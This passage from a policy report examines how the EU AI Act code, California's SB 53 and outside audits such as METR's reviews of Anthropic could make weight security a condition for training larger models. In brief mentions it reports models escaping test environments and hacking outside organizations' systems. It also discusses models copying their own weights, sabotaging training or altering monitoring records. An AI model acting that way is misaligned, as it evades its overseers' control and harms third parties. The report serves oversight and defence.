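The last step resembles a compute gate because it covers development as well as release and applies to problems the developer can foresee. A developer could turn the third step into a gate by scheduling a test at every doubling of compute. However, the code does not require developers to use compute as the trigger, and the quick tests need not meet the code's standards for rigorous evaluation. The full assessment may come only just before release, after thieves have had a chance to steal late checkpoints.

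The developer also sets the tiers and the width of the margin. It explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, though a developer acting in good faith may send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The AI Office can therefore object to a release, but it does not approve one in advance.

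The report must justify the current model. It must also describe how the developer plans to improve its models over the next six months and what protections it will add. Together with the forecasts in the framework, this is much of what a reviewer would need to judge whether protections will be ready for the next model.

### Attackers and security measures

The code's security duties apply throughout a model's life, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The developer first sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defenses should stop. These must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and "other expected threat actors". The developer must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

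The code does not explicitly mention states, but if states would obviously want a developer's model, the developer could hardly claim not to expect them to try to steal it. The code also sets no minimum level of security. It only calls for the developer to explain how far its measures follow recognized standards or guidance, such as RAND's study of weight security. A developer could choose to commit to one of RAND's levels in its Security Goal, which would give the AI Office something definite to check.

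An appendix to the EU code lists the security measures. The developer must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, which should reveal a forgotten copy on a laptop. It must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and use confidential computing "as appropriate". It must also limit how many people can reach the weights directly, review at least every six months who and what may access them, and restrict how much data can leave through the software that uses them. To guard against insiders, it must check the backgrounds of staff who could reach the weights.

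The code also counts a model that tries to copy its own weights or sabotage its training as an insider threat. Developers must therefore isolate models in sandboxes and check training data for signs of tampering. OpenAI's July incident, in which models got out of a test environment, suggests that it was sensible to include models as insider threats.

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and it may phase in the measures as its models become more capable. Some flexibility is useful because companies' systems differ, but phasing in the measures could let a developer put off slow work, such as changing its hardware, until a model already needs it. If someone steals the weights, the developer must report the breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

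### The exemption for weaker models

A model is exempt from all these security duties if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief could get something better for free. If the best open-weight model remains about three months behind the leading closed models, a leading closed model would qualify for the exemption some months after its release.

Read literally, the exemption also covers the early part of a training run, when the new model is still weaker than the best open-weight model. That is reasonable as far as theft is concerned, but the developer needs to have its defenses ready by the time the new model overtakes the open-weight one, and the developer may not notice exactly when this happens.

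The code does not define "inferior". Suppose a closed model is worse than an open-weight model at most tasks but better at designing dangerous viruses. If "inferior" means worse overall, the closed model is exempt, even though a thief could get more help designing viruses from it than from the open-weight model. The code applies a stricter test when a developer wants a lighter assessment because a new model is about as safe as an older one. Apart from negligible differences, the new model must score no higher than the older one on either tests of general ability or tests specific to the risk. Using a similar test for the security exemption would close much of this gap.

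The exemption also removes the duties against sabotage, which can matter for a popular model whatever its rank.

### What the EU has enforced

The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list either. Developers that have not signed must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

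The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

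The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their risk duties. The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, AFP reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and a spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright.

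On September 11, the same spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. All three measures affect whether people in the EU can use a model, but none would stop a developer from training the next one.

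The first serious test concerns incidents in summer 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems. The Commission asked both companies for more information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. It was still assessing the companies' replies and had not imposed any measure on either company over the incidents.

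The Commission may find that the Act does not cover the incidents, because it exempts research activities and the models escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Stanciuc's account suggests one way to avoid the exemption, by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the code's condition on further development may in effect be voluntary until a model goes on sale.

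### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

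According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. It must also describe how the developer decides whether protections are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively internally, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use. SB 53 is therefore clearer than the AI Act about the period before release.

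SB 53 requires developers to describe their security but does not set a level that it must reach. A developer could say that it encrypts its weights and restricts access without saying which attackers this would stop. It may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Some redaction is unavoidable, but it makes the published text even less useful for comparing companies.

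California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. A developer can be penalized for breaking its own published framework, so the law gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and SB 53 did not require the company to keep it.

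SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but it gives neither that office nor the Attorney General the power to refuse or halt a training run.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, came closer to making safeguards a condition for training, though it would have restricted only the release of models. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), that version required companies to have reasonable safeguards and cybersecurity, and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that made it focus more on disclosure, as SB 53 does. Under that agreement, the law takes effect on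 January 1, 2027.

Federal review of models with dangerous cyber abilities has relied on cooperation from developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after release. Testing before release can reveal a dangerous ability before customers get the model, but the agreements do not give the government a veto over training. For example, OpenAI did not need any agency's approval to restart its largest training run in August 2026.

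### How OpenAI applies both laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, is both the document that SB 53 requires and the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU code. It defines severe harm much more broadly than the company's Preparedness Framework and counts any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI divides cyber risk into three tiers. The highest tier closely matches the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so Astra would presumably belong in it. The security section follows the headings of the EU code's appendix, which makes the two easy to compare.

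| Subject | What the EU code asks for | What OpenAI publicly commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | A goal that specifies which attackers to stop | Protection from unauthorized access, with no class of attacker specified |
| Stored weights | A register of all copies, encryption, and alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs, and approval by several people |
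| Access to weights in use | Authorized people and software only, with limits on output | Authorized staff only, regular reviews of access, and rate limits |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes for models, and checks for tampered training data | Screening, staff training, monitoring for unusual activity, and sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections |
| Confirmation | Frequent red-teaming, and outside reviews if the developer lacks the expertise | Red-teaming, penetration tests, audits and certification under general security standards |

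OpenAI has built a recognizable security program around both laws, but an outsider could not use it to decide whether the company is ready for a larger training run. OpenAI lists the same measures for every risk tier, so it is unclear what would change if a model became more dangerous. OpenAI says the list is not exhaustive, and the AI Office has a right to the unredacted framework, which may contain more detail. The certifications show that OpenAI's security program is organized, but not that it could stop a leading state from stealing the weights.

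The framework's scope is a bigger problem. Its risk procedures apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They apply to internal models only sometimes, when the risk is that a model will evade oversight. For a research model that OpenAI never means to release, like the main one in the July incident, the framework might cover the risk of escape but not the risk that the model helps someone with biological weapons.

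OpenAI's framework also softens the code's condition on development. It says that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, but if the risk is too high, the only explicit consequence is that OpenAI will not deploy the model without further protections. The framework mentions an updated release or signs that a model's risk has changed as triggers for lighter tests, but not training compute, which the code suggests. In August, OpenAI held back its largest run anyway, which was more than the framework requires.

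### Whether the law binds rivals equally

The best reason to make these duties legally binding is that a careful developer can otherwise lose ground to a careless one, a problem that Anthropic and OpenAI both raised. The EU can fine any developer that sells an advanced model in its market, and the fines grow with sales, so a company that skimps on security to get ahead risks a penalty that its more careful rivals avoid.

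This works only if compliance means roughly the same thing for everyone. Under the code, one developer could defend against criminals while another defends against leading intelligence services, and both could argue that their security is appropriate. The more careful company would still bear most of the cost. The AI Office could narrow this gap by publishing the minimum class of attacker it expects developers to resist at each risk tier. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter recommended updating it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a US federal law to let agencies set binding standards in a similar way.

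Self-assessment is less troubling under the EU rules than under a company's own policy, because the company's judgment is not final. The AI Office can run its own tests of the model, and it has opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). But the code normally requires independent evaluators for the model, while it asks for independent security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. Stricter rules for security reviews than for model evaluations would make more sense, since outsiders can at least try a released model themselves.

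The AI Office may also have too few people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chapter's lead drafters had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Checking a data center's defenses also takes different skills from testing a model.

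Training outside the EU is the hardest problem for European law. The Commission's strongest threat is to close the EU market, which matters to OpenAI or Google but not to a developer that never sells there. Even a company that wants European customers can train a model abroad and use it internally for months before the full assessment is due. California is better placed to supervise the developers based there, but it makes them disclose their protections without setting a standard those protections must meet. Combining the EU's condition on development with California's explicit coverage of unreleased weights would bring the law much closer to making security and safeguards a condition for training larger models.

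The EU's notification rule is a useful starting point. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which can happen before training ends. If legislators gave it the power, the Commission could then require proof of weight security before letting the training run continue. This requirement would need a higher threshold, because the chapter's lead drafters warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They had written the rules with only about five to 15 developers in mind.

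## METR's 2026 review and the auditing of protections

A regulator demanding proof of weight security would need someone able to judge it. Outsiders have rarely had that chance at a leading developer. The best-documented attempts are METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but they deal with misalignment and automated research, so they are better evidence of how outside review works than of whether anyone could steal Claude's weights.

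### What METR found in October

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated October 20, 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more information for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic also shared internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff.

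Anthropic argued that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that monitoring and other barriers may still prevent a catastrophe if either claim is wrong. It thought these barriers were likely to contain a problem it already knew about, but only somewhat likely to contain pervasive misalignment it had missed.

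METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

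For a compute gate, this is close to a failing result. A larger run is meant to produce a more capable model, so a finding of low risk that depends on limited capability may no longer hold after the run, while one that depended on good safeguards would be more likely to still hold. The withheld examples also support giving reviewers access, since a reader of only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favorably.

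METR's 2026 review was not an audit of weight security. The reviewers read the Risk Report, which covers weight security only in part of an appendix, and did not test any defenses.

### The missing audit of weight security

No outside audit of weight security at a leading developer appears to be public. The closest is a *Financial Times* story of December 4, 2026, about security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both developers' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

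Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a serious limitation, because many of the SL3 measures, such as two-person approval for changes to sensitive code, can't be seen from outside. But Anthropic's own account supports the main point. Faisal reports that in its August Risk Report, the company said its security is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that its competitors' security falls short of this standard too.

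If the reviews are right, the two companies had moved up by about one level at most since May 2025, when Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2. News reports differ slightly on the result. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) places the companies "at or just below" level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below it. Nobody could determine which is correct without access inside the companies, yet the difference would decide whether they could train under a rule that required SL3.

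### Anthropic's rules for outside reviews

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only in certain circumstances. According to Anthropic, since version 3.2 (April 2026) the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it can approve the reviewers the company selects. This makes it harder for executives to choose a friendly reviewer, although they still pick the candidates. A separate outside check, held about once a year, covers only whether the company followed the policy's procedures. Anthropic could pass that check with poor security if it completed every required step on time.

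Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review and redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor points after hearing Anthropic's comments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes a different arrangement, which Anthropic announced on October 15. Six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a workspace. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

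Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and used it heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers had to take more of the result on trust, even though the reviewers had gained much better access.

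A review can still change what a company does. In May 2026, METR published its assessment of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR issued a second version of its review to cover them. A revised document is a modest result, however, and none of these reviews gave METR the power to delay a training run, which a gate would require.

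### Checking documents against a list

The simplest way to check protections is to take a list of controls, such as the appendix to the EU code, and ask the developer for evidence that each one exists. For weight security, this would show whether a company keeps a register of copies and checks the backgrounds of people who can access the weights. This method is fairly cheap, and two reviewers using the same list should reach similar results.

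The weakness of reviewing documents is that they describe what is supposed to happen, which may not be what does happen. A register of model weights that staff compile by hand will omit any copy they have forgotten. For misuse safeguards, a reviewer can confirm that a developer has classifiers and a team to fix bypasses, but not how long an expert would need to get past the classifiers. Anthropic would have passed a checklist that covered only whether Claude had classifiers against biological weapons throughout the 11 months in which those classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations.

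Companies also tend to interpret events in their own favor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including one about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter blamed a misconfiguration for incidents where Claude had hacked outsiders, and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A reviewer relying on the letter would have looked for the wrong kind of fault.

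The most detailed exercise of this kind, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covers only public promises. It grades the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion gets a score from 0 percent, if the framework does not mention it, to 100 percent, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

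| Developer | Overall | Treatment of risks, including security and misuse safeguards | Governance, including audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing promise on every criterion | 54% | 54% | 75% |

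The last row is the most useful for anyone writing a common rule. A developer that copied the best existing promise on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies cannot easily call such promises impractical when a rival has already made them. The gap is widest in governance, where seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues want every framework to consist of if-then rules. If a measure of danger reaches a stated value, a measure of protection must reach a stated value too. They complain that developers' thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which aren't tied to any measurable condition. All 12 developers scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. For weight security, an auditor can't measure whether protection is "adequate". A testable version might specify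 that at most 20 people can copy the weights, that no server can send out more than a set amount of data a day, and that a named class of attacker should have less than a stated chance of success in a year. An auditor could check the first two directly. The third would still require judgment, but any disagreement would be about the same number.

The scores reward developers for what they promise rather than for how secure they are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could promise outside audits and then hire auditors with too little expertise. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised, and that the final version of its framework omitted capability thresholds that were in the draft. Anthropic earned its top score with version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer included a promise to pause. High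 scores for a framework are therefore weak evidence of what a developer will do when its promises become difficult to keep.

### Attacking the system under agreed rules

A reviewer can learn more by hiring people to break in. The developer and the testers first agree on which systems are in scope, how long the test will last, which methods are off limits, and whom to call if something goes wrong. The testers can try to copy a worthless file the same size as the weights, to avoid endangering the real ones. They can also start with an ordinary employee's access, which shows how far a malicious insider could get.

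Such a test finds weaknesses that no list would include, particularly combinations of small errors that are harmless separately but together let an attacker in. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic presumably had its own people looking for such flaws, so the result supports bringing in outsiders. Mock attacks on nuclear sites have likewise exposed failures despite guards, fences and extensive rules.

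Some of the most important attacks on weights are hard to test this way. Testers cannot lawfully blackmail an engineer, and they are unlikely to spend two years placing an agent on the staff or tampering with chips before delivery. So although a successful break-in proves that a developer is not ready, a failed attempt is little evidence that the developer meets SL4 or SL5.

The method suits misuse safeguards better, because the attacker is usually a customer with an account, and testers can do everything that customer could do. Outsiders can also attack several developers' models in the same way and compare the results, as FAR.AI did in July 2026. Along with its ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, built entirely from defenses that at least some leading developers already use. The standard resembles the last row of the table of framework scores, except that its defenses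 are in operation. A regulator that adopted such a standard would not have to prove that it was feasible, but would have to keep raising it, since a defense that is common today may be inadequate for a more capable model.

### Continuous technical evidence

Both methods cover only the days when someone examined the system. A developer could instead send the reviewer evidence from its machines continuously. For weight security, this might include automatic searches for copies of the weights, records of everyone who gained access to them, measurements of outgoing data, and signed reports from the hardware confirming which software is running. For misuse safeguards, the evidence might show what share of conversations passed through the classifiers and whether the developer noticed test attacks that the reviewer sent at random.

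Automatic checks have the greatest advantage over random inspections when mistakes are rare. Suppose a developer has 10,000 laptops and servers, and one holds a forgotten copy of the weights. An auditor who inspects 500 of them at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it, while an automatic search of every machine should find it within days. A count of unfiltered conversations could have revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers on the first day if it had included contractors' conversations.

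That condition is the weak point of the approach. Monitoring covers only the machines and routes that someone thought to monitor, so it would miss a copy of the weights on a device that isn't in the inventory. An intruder or a misaligned model with administrator access might alter the records, so the reviewer needs copies of the records that the developer's staff cannot change. Even perfect records would not show whether a defense is strong enough. They could confirm that a limit on outgoing data was working all year, but not whether a skilled attacker could have got around it.

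| Method | Weight security | Misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Checking documents | Finds missing controls and excessive access; misses forgotten copies and rules that staff ignore | Finds missing layers and untrained response teams; misses classifiers that are easy to fool |
| Attacking the system | Finds flaws that combine into a way in; misses most bribery, planted staff and tampered hardware | Finds working bypasses; misses those that need more time or skill than the testers have |
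| Continuous evidence | Finds stray copies, unusual access and lapses between reviews; misses unmonitored devices and untried attacks | Finds unfiltered traffic and slow repairs; misses harmful answers that no detector recognizes |

A gate would need all three kinds of evidence. Document review would come first because it can quickly identify developers that are clearly unprepared. If hundreds of people can copy a company's weights, there is little point in paying experts to attack its protections. Experts would test the remaining developers by attacking their protections before the run starts. Evidence would then have to be collected continuously throughout the run, because that is when new checkpoints appear.

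### How much trust a finding deserves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by a group led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes rating the rigor of audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The group also wants auditors to examine the whole organization as well as its models, which is essential for weight security because a thief may enter through a supplier or an office network unrelated to the model.

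Assurance levels describe how far an outsider can rely on a statement about a company's defenses, while RAND's levels describe how strong the defenses are. An AAL-4 audit could reliably show that a company's defenses are weak. A gate therefore has to specify both, for example SL3 defenses confirmed by an audit that does not rely on the company's own claims. METR's October review would be hard to place above the lowest assurance level because it was a light reading of one document that the company wrote.

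Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of the developers that apply for approval are not ready, and that reviewers never reject a ready one. If a light review catches 60 percent of the unready developers, about 15 percent of the developers it approves will be unready. If a thorough review catches 95 percent, the figure falls to about 2 percent. Whether the improvement is worth the money and delay depends on how much harm a theft of the weights would do. A light review may be enough for a small increase in compute by a developer with a good record, but not for the first model that could automate AI research.

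The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make standard claims about safety that an outsider could verify or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". This seems right for misalignment, and METR's difficulties with the August report are a good example.

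Her objection is weaker for weight security and misuse safeguards. People already know what a stolen file is, how to count who can open it, and how to tell whether a model gave instructions for a weapon. Security firms have tested networks for decades. These fields still lack agreed thresholds and evidence about the strongest attackers. An auditor could therefore start with claims about SL2 and SL3 while the methods for SL4, SL5 and misalignment are still developing.

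### Auditors as a security risk

Each person given access to a developer's systems is another person a thief could bribe or hack. An auditing group may be easier to break into than the company it inspects, and its files could contain a list of ways into the company's systems. Developers can therefore reasonably hesitate to give outsiders access to their most sensitive systems, but a developer with something to hide can use the same argument.

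Auditors can assess weight security without a copy of the weights. They need network designs, access records and permission to test, so RAND's suggested limit of 20 people could stay in place. Anthropic provides METR's team with company hardware and workspace, which should help keep sensitive documents on Anthropic's systems. METR published its general approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026. Auditors of an SL4 or SL5 facility should probably undergo the same vetting as its staff. A government or another independent body should decide who passes, because a developer could use the vetting to exclude auditors it dislikes.

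Published findings can also help thieves, for example by revealing that a company has not fixed a flaw in a certain access tool. But a regulator could publish the result, the date, the class of attacker considered and the number of serious weaknesses still open, while keeping the technical details private until the developer has fixed the weaknesses. The December news reports placed two companies on RAND's scale without giving thieves any useful information.

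Anthropic's redactions in November had a different purpose. According to METR, the company said they removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may justify withholding information from the public, since faster competitors could make the race more dangerous, but it does not justify withholding it from a regulator bound to secrecy. Cotra points out that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment, so a gate might never improve if all its evidence stayed secret. One compromise would be to publish the full reasoning once the model is obsolete and the weaknesses are gone.

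### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer selects it and can withdraw its access. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, covers the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor, along with the alternatives. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

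Some of the evidence comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts people from the labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the job. Gyges also disputes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, which is weak because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

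METR's record is better than this criticism would predict. It published its harsh verdict on the August report while Anthropic still held a veto, and it had already found the February report's argument inadequate. But neither finding threatened to harm Anthropic much. The real test would be a finding that stopped a training run worth billions of dollars, which no outside reviewer of a leading developer has yet been in a position to make. Conflicts of interest also arise unintentionally in small fields. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their grading, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The graders disclosed this, but a regulator would want a different grader.

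The remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. A public body could assign auditors, pay them from a levy on all leading developers, and appoint them for fixed terms during which no company could dismiss them. This would address conflicts of interest over fees and access more easily than those arising from friendships. It would not increase the supply of qualified auditors. People who understand both frontier models and attacks by intelligence services are scarce, and many work for the developers or for governments. A strict rule against past ties might exclude everyone qualified, so in the first years a mixed team may be better, with security specialists from outside the AI industry checking the judgment of insiders.

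### When a pass expires

Even an excellent audit describes a system that is already changing. METR published its review of the automated research section on November 5, 2026, but its main finding was about the models Anthropic had on July 15, just over 16 weeks earlier. If effective compute at the leading developers grows fifteenfold a year, it more than doubled in that time. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic announced in its stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research.

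Security can deteriorate within a month of an audit. If a developer opens a data center, gives a new contractor access or connects a new tool to its training cluster, the last audit no longer covers everything. A fixed yearly audit would usually be too infrequent, but a full audit every month would exhaust the auditors and give outsiders permanent access to sensitive systems.

An approval could instead list the events that end it. The affected part would need a new review if the weights were held at a new site, the number of people with access rose sharply, a serious incident occurred, or a new model substantially improved what attackers can do. The reviewer would learn of some of these events from continuous evidence, without waiting for the developer to report them. If the evidence stopped arriving, the run would pause until the evidence resumed, much as a run now pauses under OpenAI's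 guidelines when staff miss a priority alert. The developer would then have a strong reason to keep supplying evidence, because any gap would delay training.

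## Proposals for an international condition and the nuclear precedent

A regulator can hold back a training run only within its jurisdiction. If the United States required strong weight security before a larger run and China did not, Chinese developers could go ahead without it, and American developers could cite that as a reason to drop the rule. Several proposals would therefore make the condition international, modeled heavily on how governments control nuclear material. But the most capable thieves work for states that an international agreement would need as members, a problem that a purely national rule can avoid.

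### From notifying the government to getting its approval

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could grow out of existing rules: national regulation of the largest training runs, an international agency to monitor it, an agreement to sell the best AI chips only to countries that comply, and a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest runs. Belfield expects the whole structure to take years or decades to build. The paper dates from September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025.

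National regulation would start with duties to report and become stricter as models become more capable.

| Subject | Early duty | Possible later duty |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | Notify the government | Submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval |
| Protection of the weights | Report digital and physical security | Meet set standards, such as RAND's security levels |
| Data centers | Report large centers and large foreign customers | Provide usage reports and accept audits and inspections |
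| Finished model | Share the company's own test results | Pass independent tests and get permission to deploy |

An application for approval would probably include a safety case, details of information security and plans for testing. The run should not go ahead unless regulators were satisfied that the risks were low enough. This compute gate could cover protections as well as the model. But Belfield does not match security levels to models, so a regulator would still have to decide whether a given run needs SL3 or SL5. Belfield judged in 2024 that no company met SL3, and predicts that companies will not move to SL4 or SL5 voluntarily unless the government requires their competitors to do the same and helps them all get there.

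Regulators would halt training runs that broke the rules, such as undeclared runs, and could punish the developer and the data center. To find undeclared runs, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. This seems a good way to catch secret training, but it would not catch a developer that declared its run but didn't secure the weights well.

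The rules would be enforced by letting only developers that accepted oversight accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run. Losing its chip supply might matter more than a fine to a company determined to train the next model, though the company could still use the chips it already had. The chips themselves might eventually enforce the rules. Belfield describes a feature that would keep them from starting a large run until several parties had approved it cryptographically. Engineers would first have to develop this feature without making the chips much slower or less secure.

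### An agency modeled on the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards for nuclear facilities, inspects them and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same three tasks. It would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the policies they promised, and later add remote monitoring and visits to data centers. If a company's policy called for a certain level of security once its models reached a threshold, the agency could check whether the company had met that level.

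The paper is cautious about inspections because of their history. Soviet objections to them held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Data center inspectors might therefore check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. They would learn few secrets this way, but also almost nothing about who can copy the weights. To confirm SL3 or SL4, they would need to see access records, network designs and vetting procedures, which a rival's intelligence service would also want.

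An international agency also might not be ready in time. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would not settle its inspection rules until 2040.

The fear of theft also affects who could join. Belfield sees an advantage in including China, since countries in the same agency would be less likely to undercut each other on security, but considers an agency of US allies more likely, partly because of concern about Chinese espionage. Belfield would exclude adversaries from the joint training project, arguing that including one would create an unacceptable risk of theft. They would receive redacted risk assessments and other evidence that the project did not threaten them. Excluding adversaries would be a sensible way to protect the project's weights, but it would leave China's own training runs outside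 the rule.

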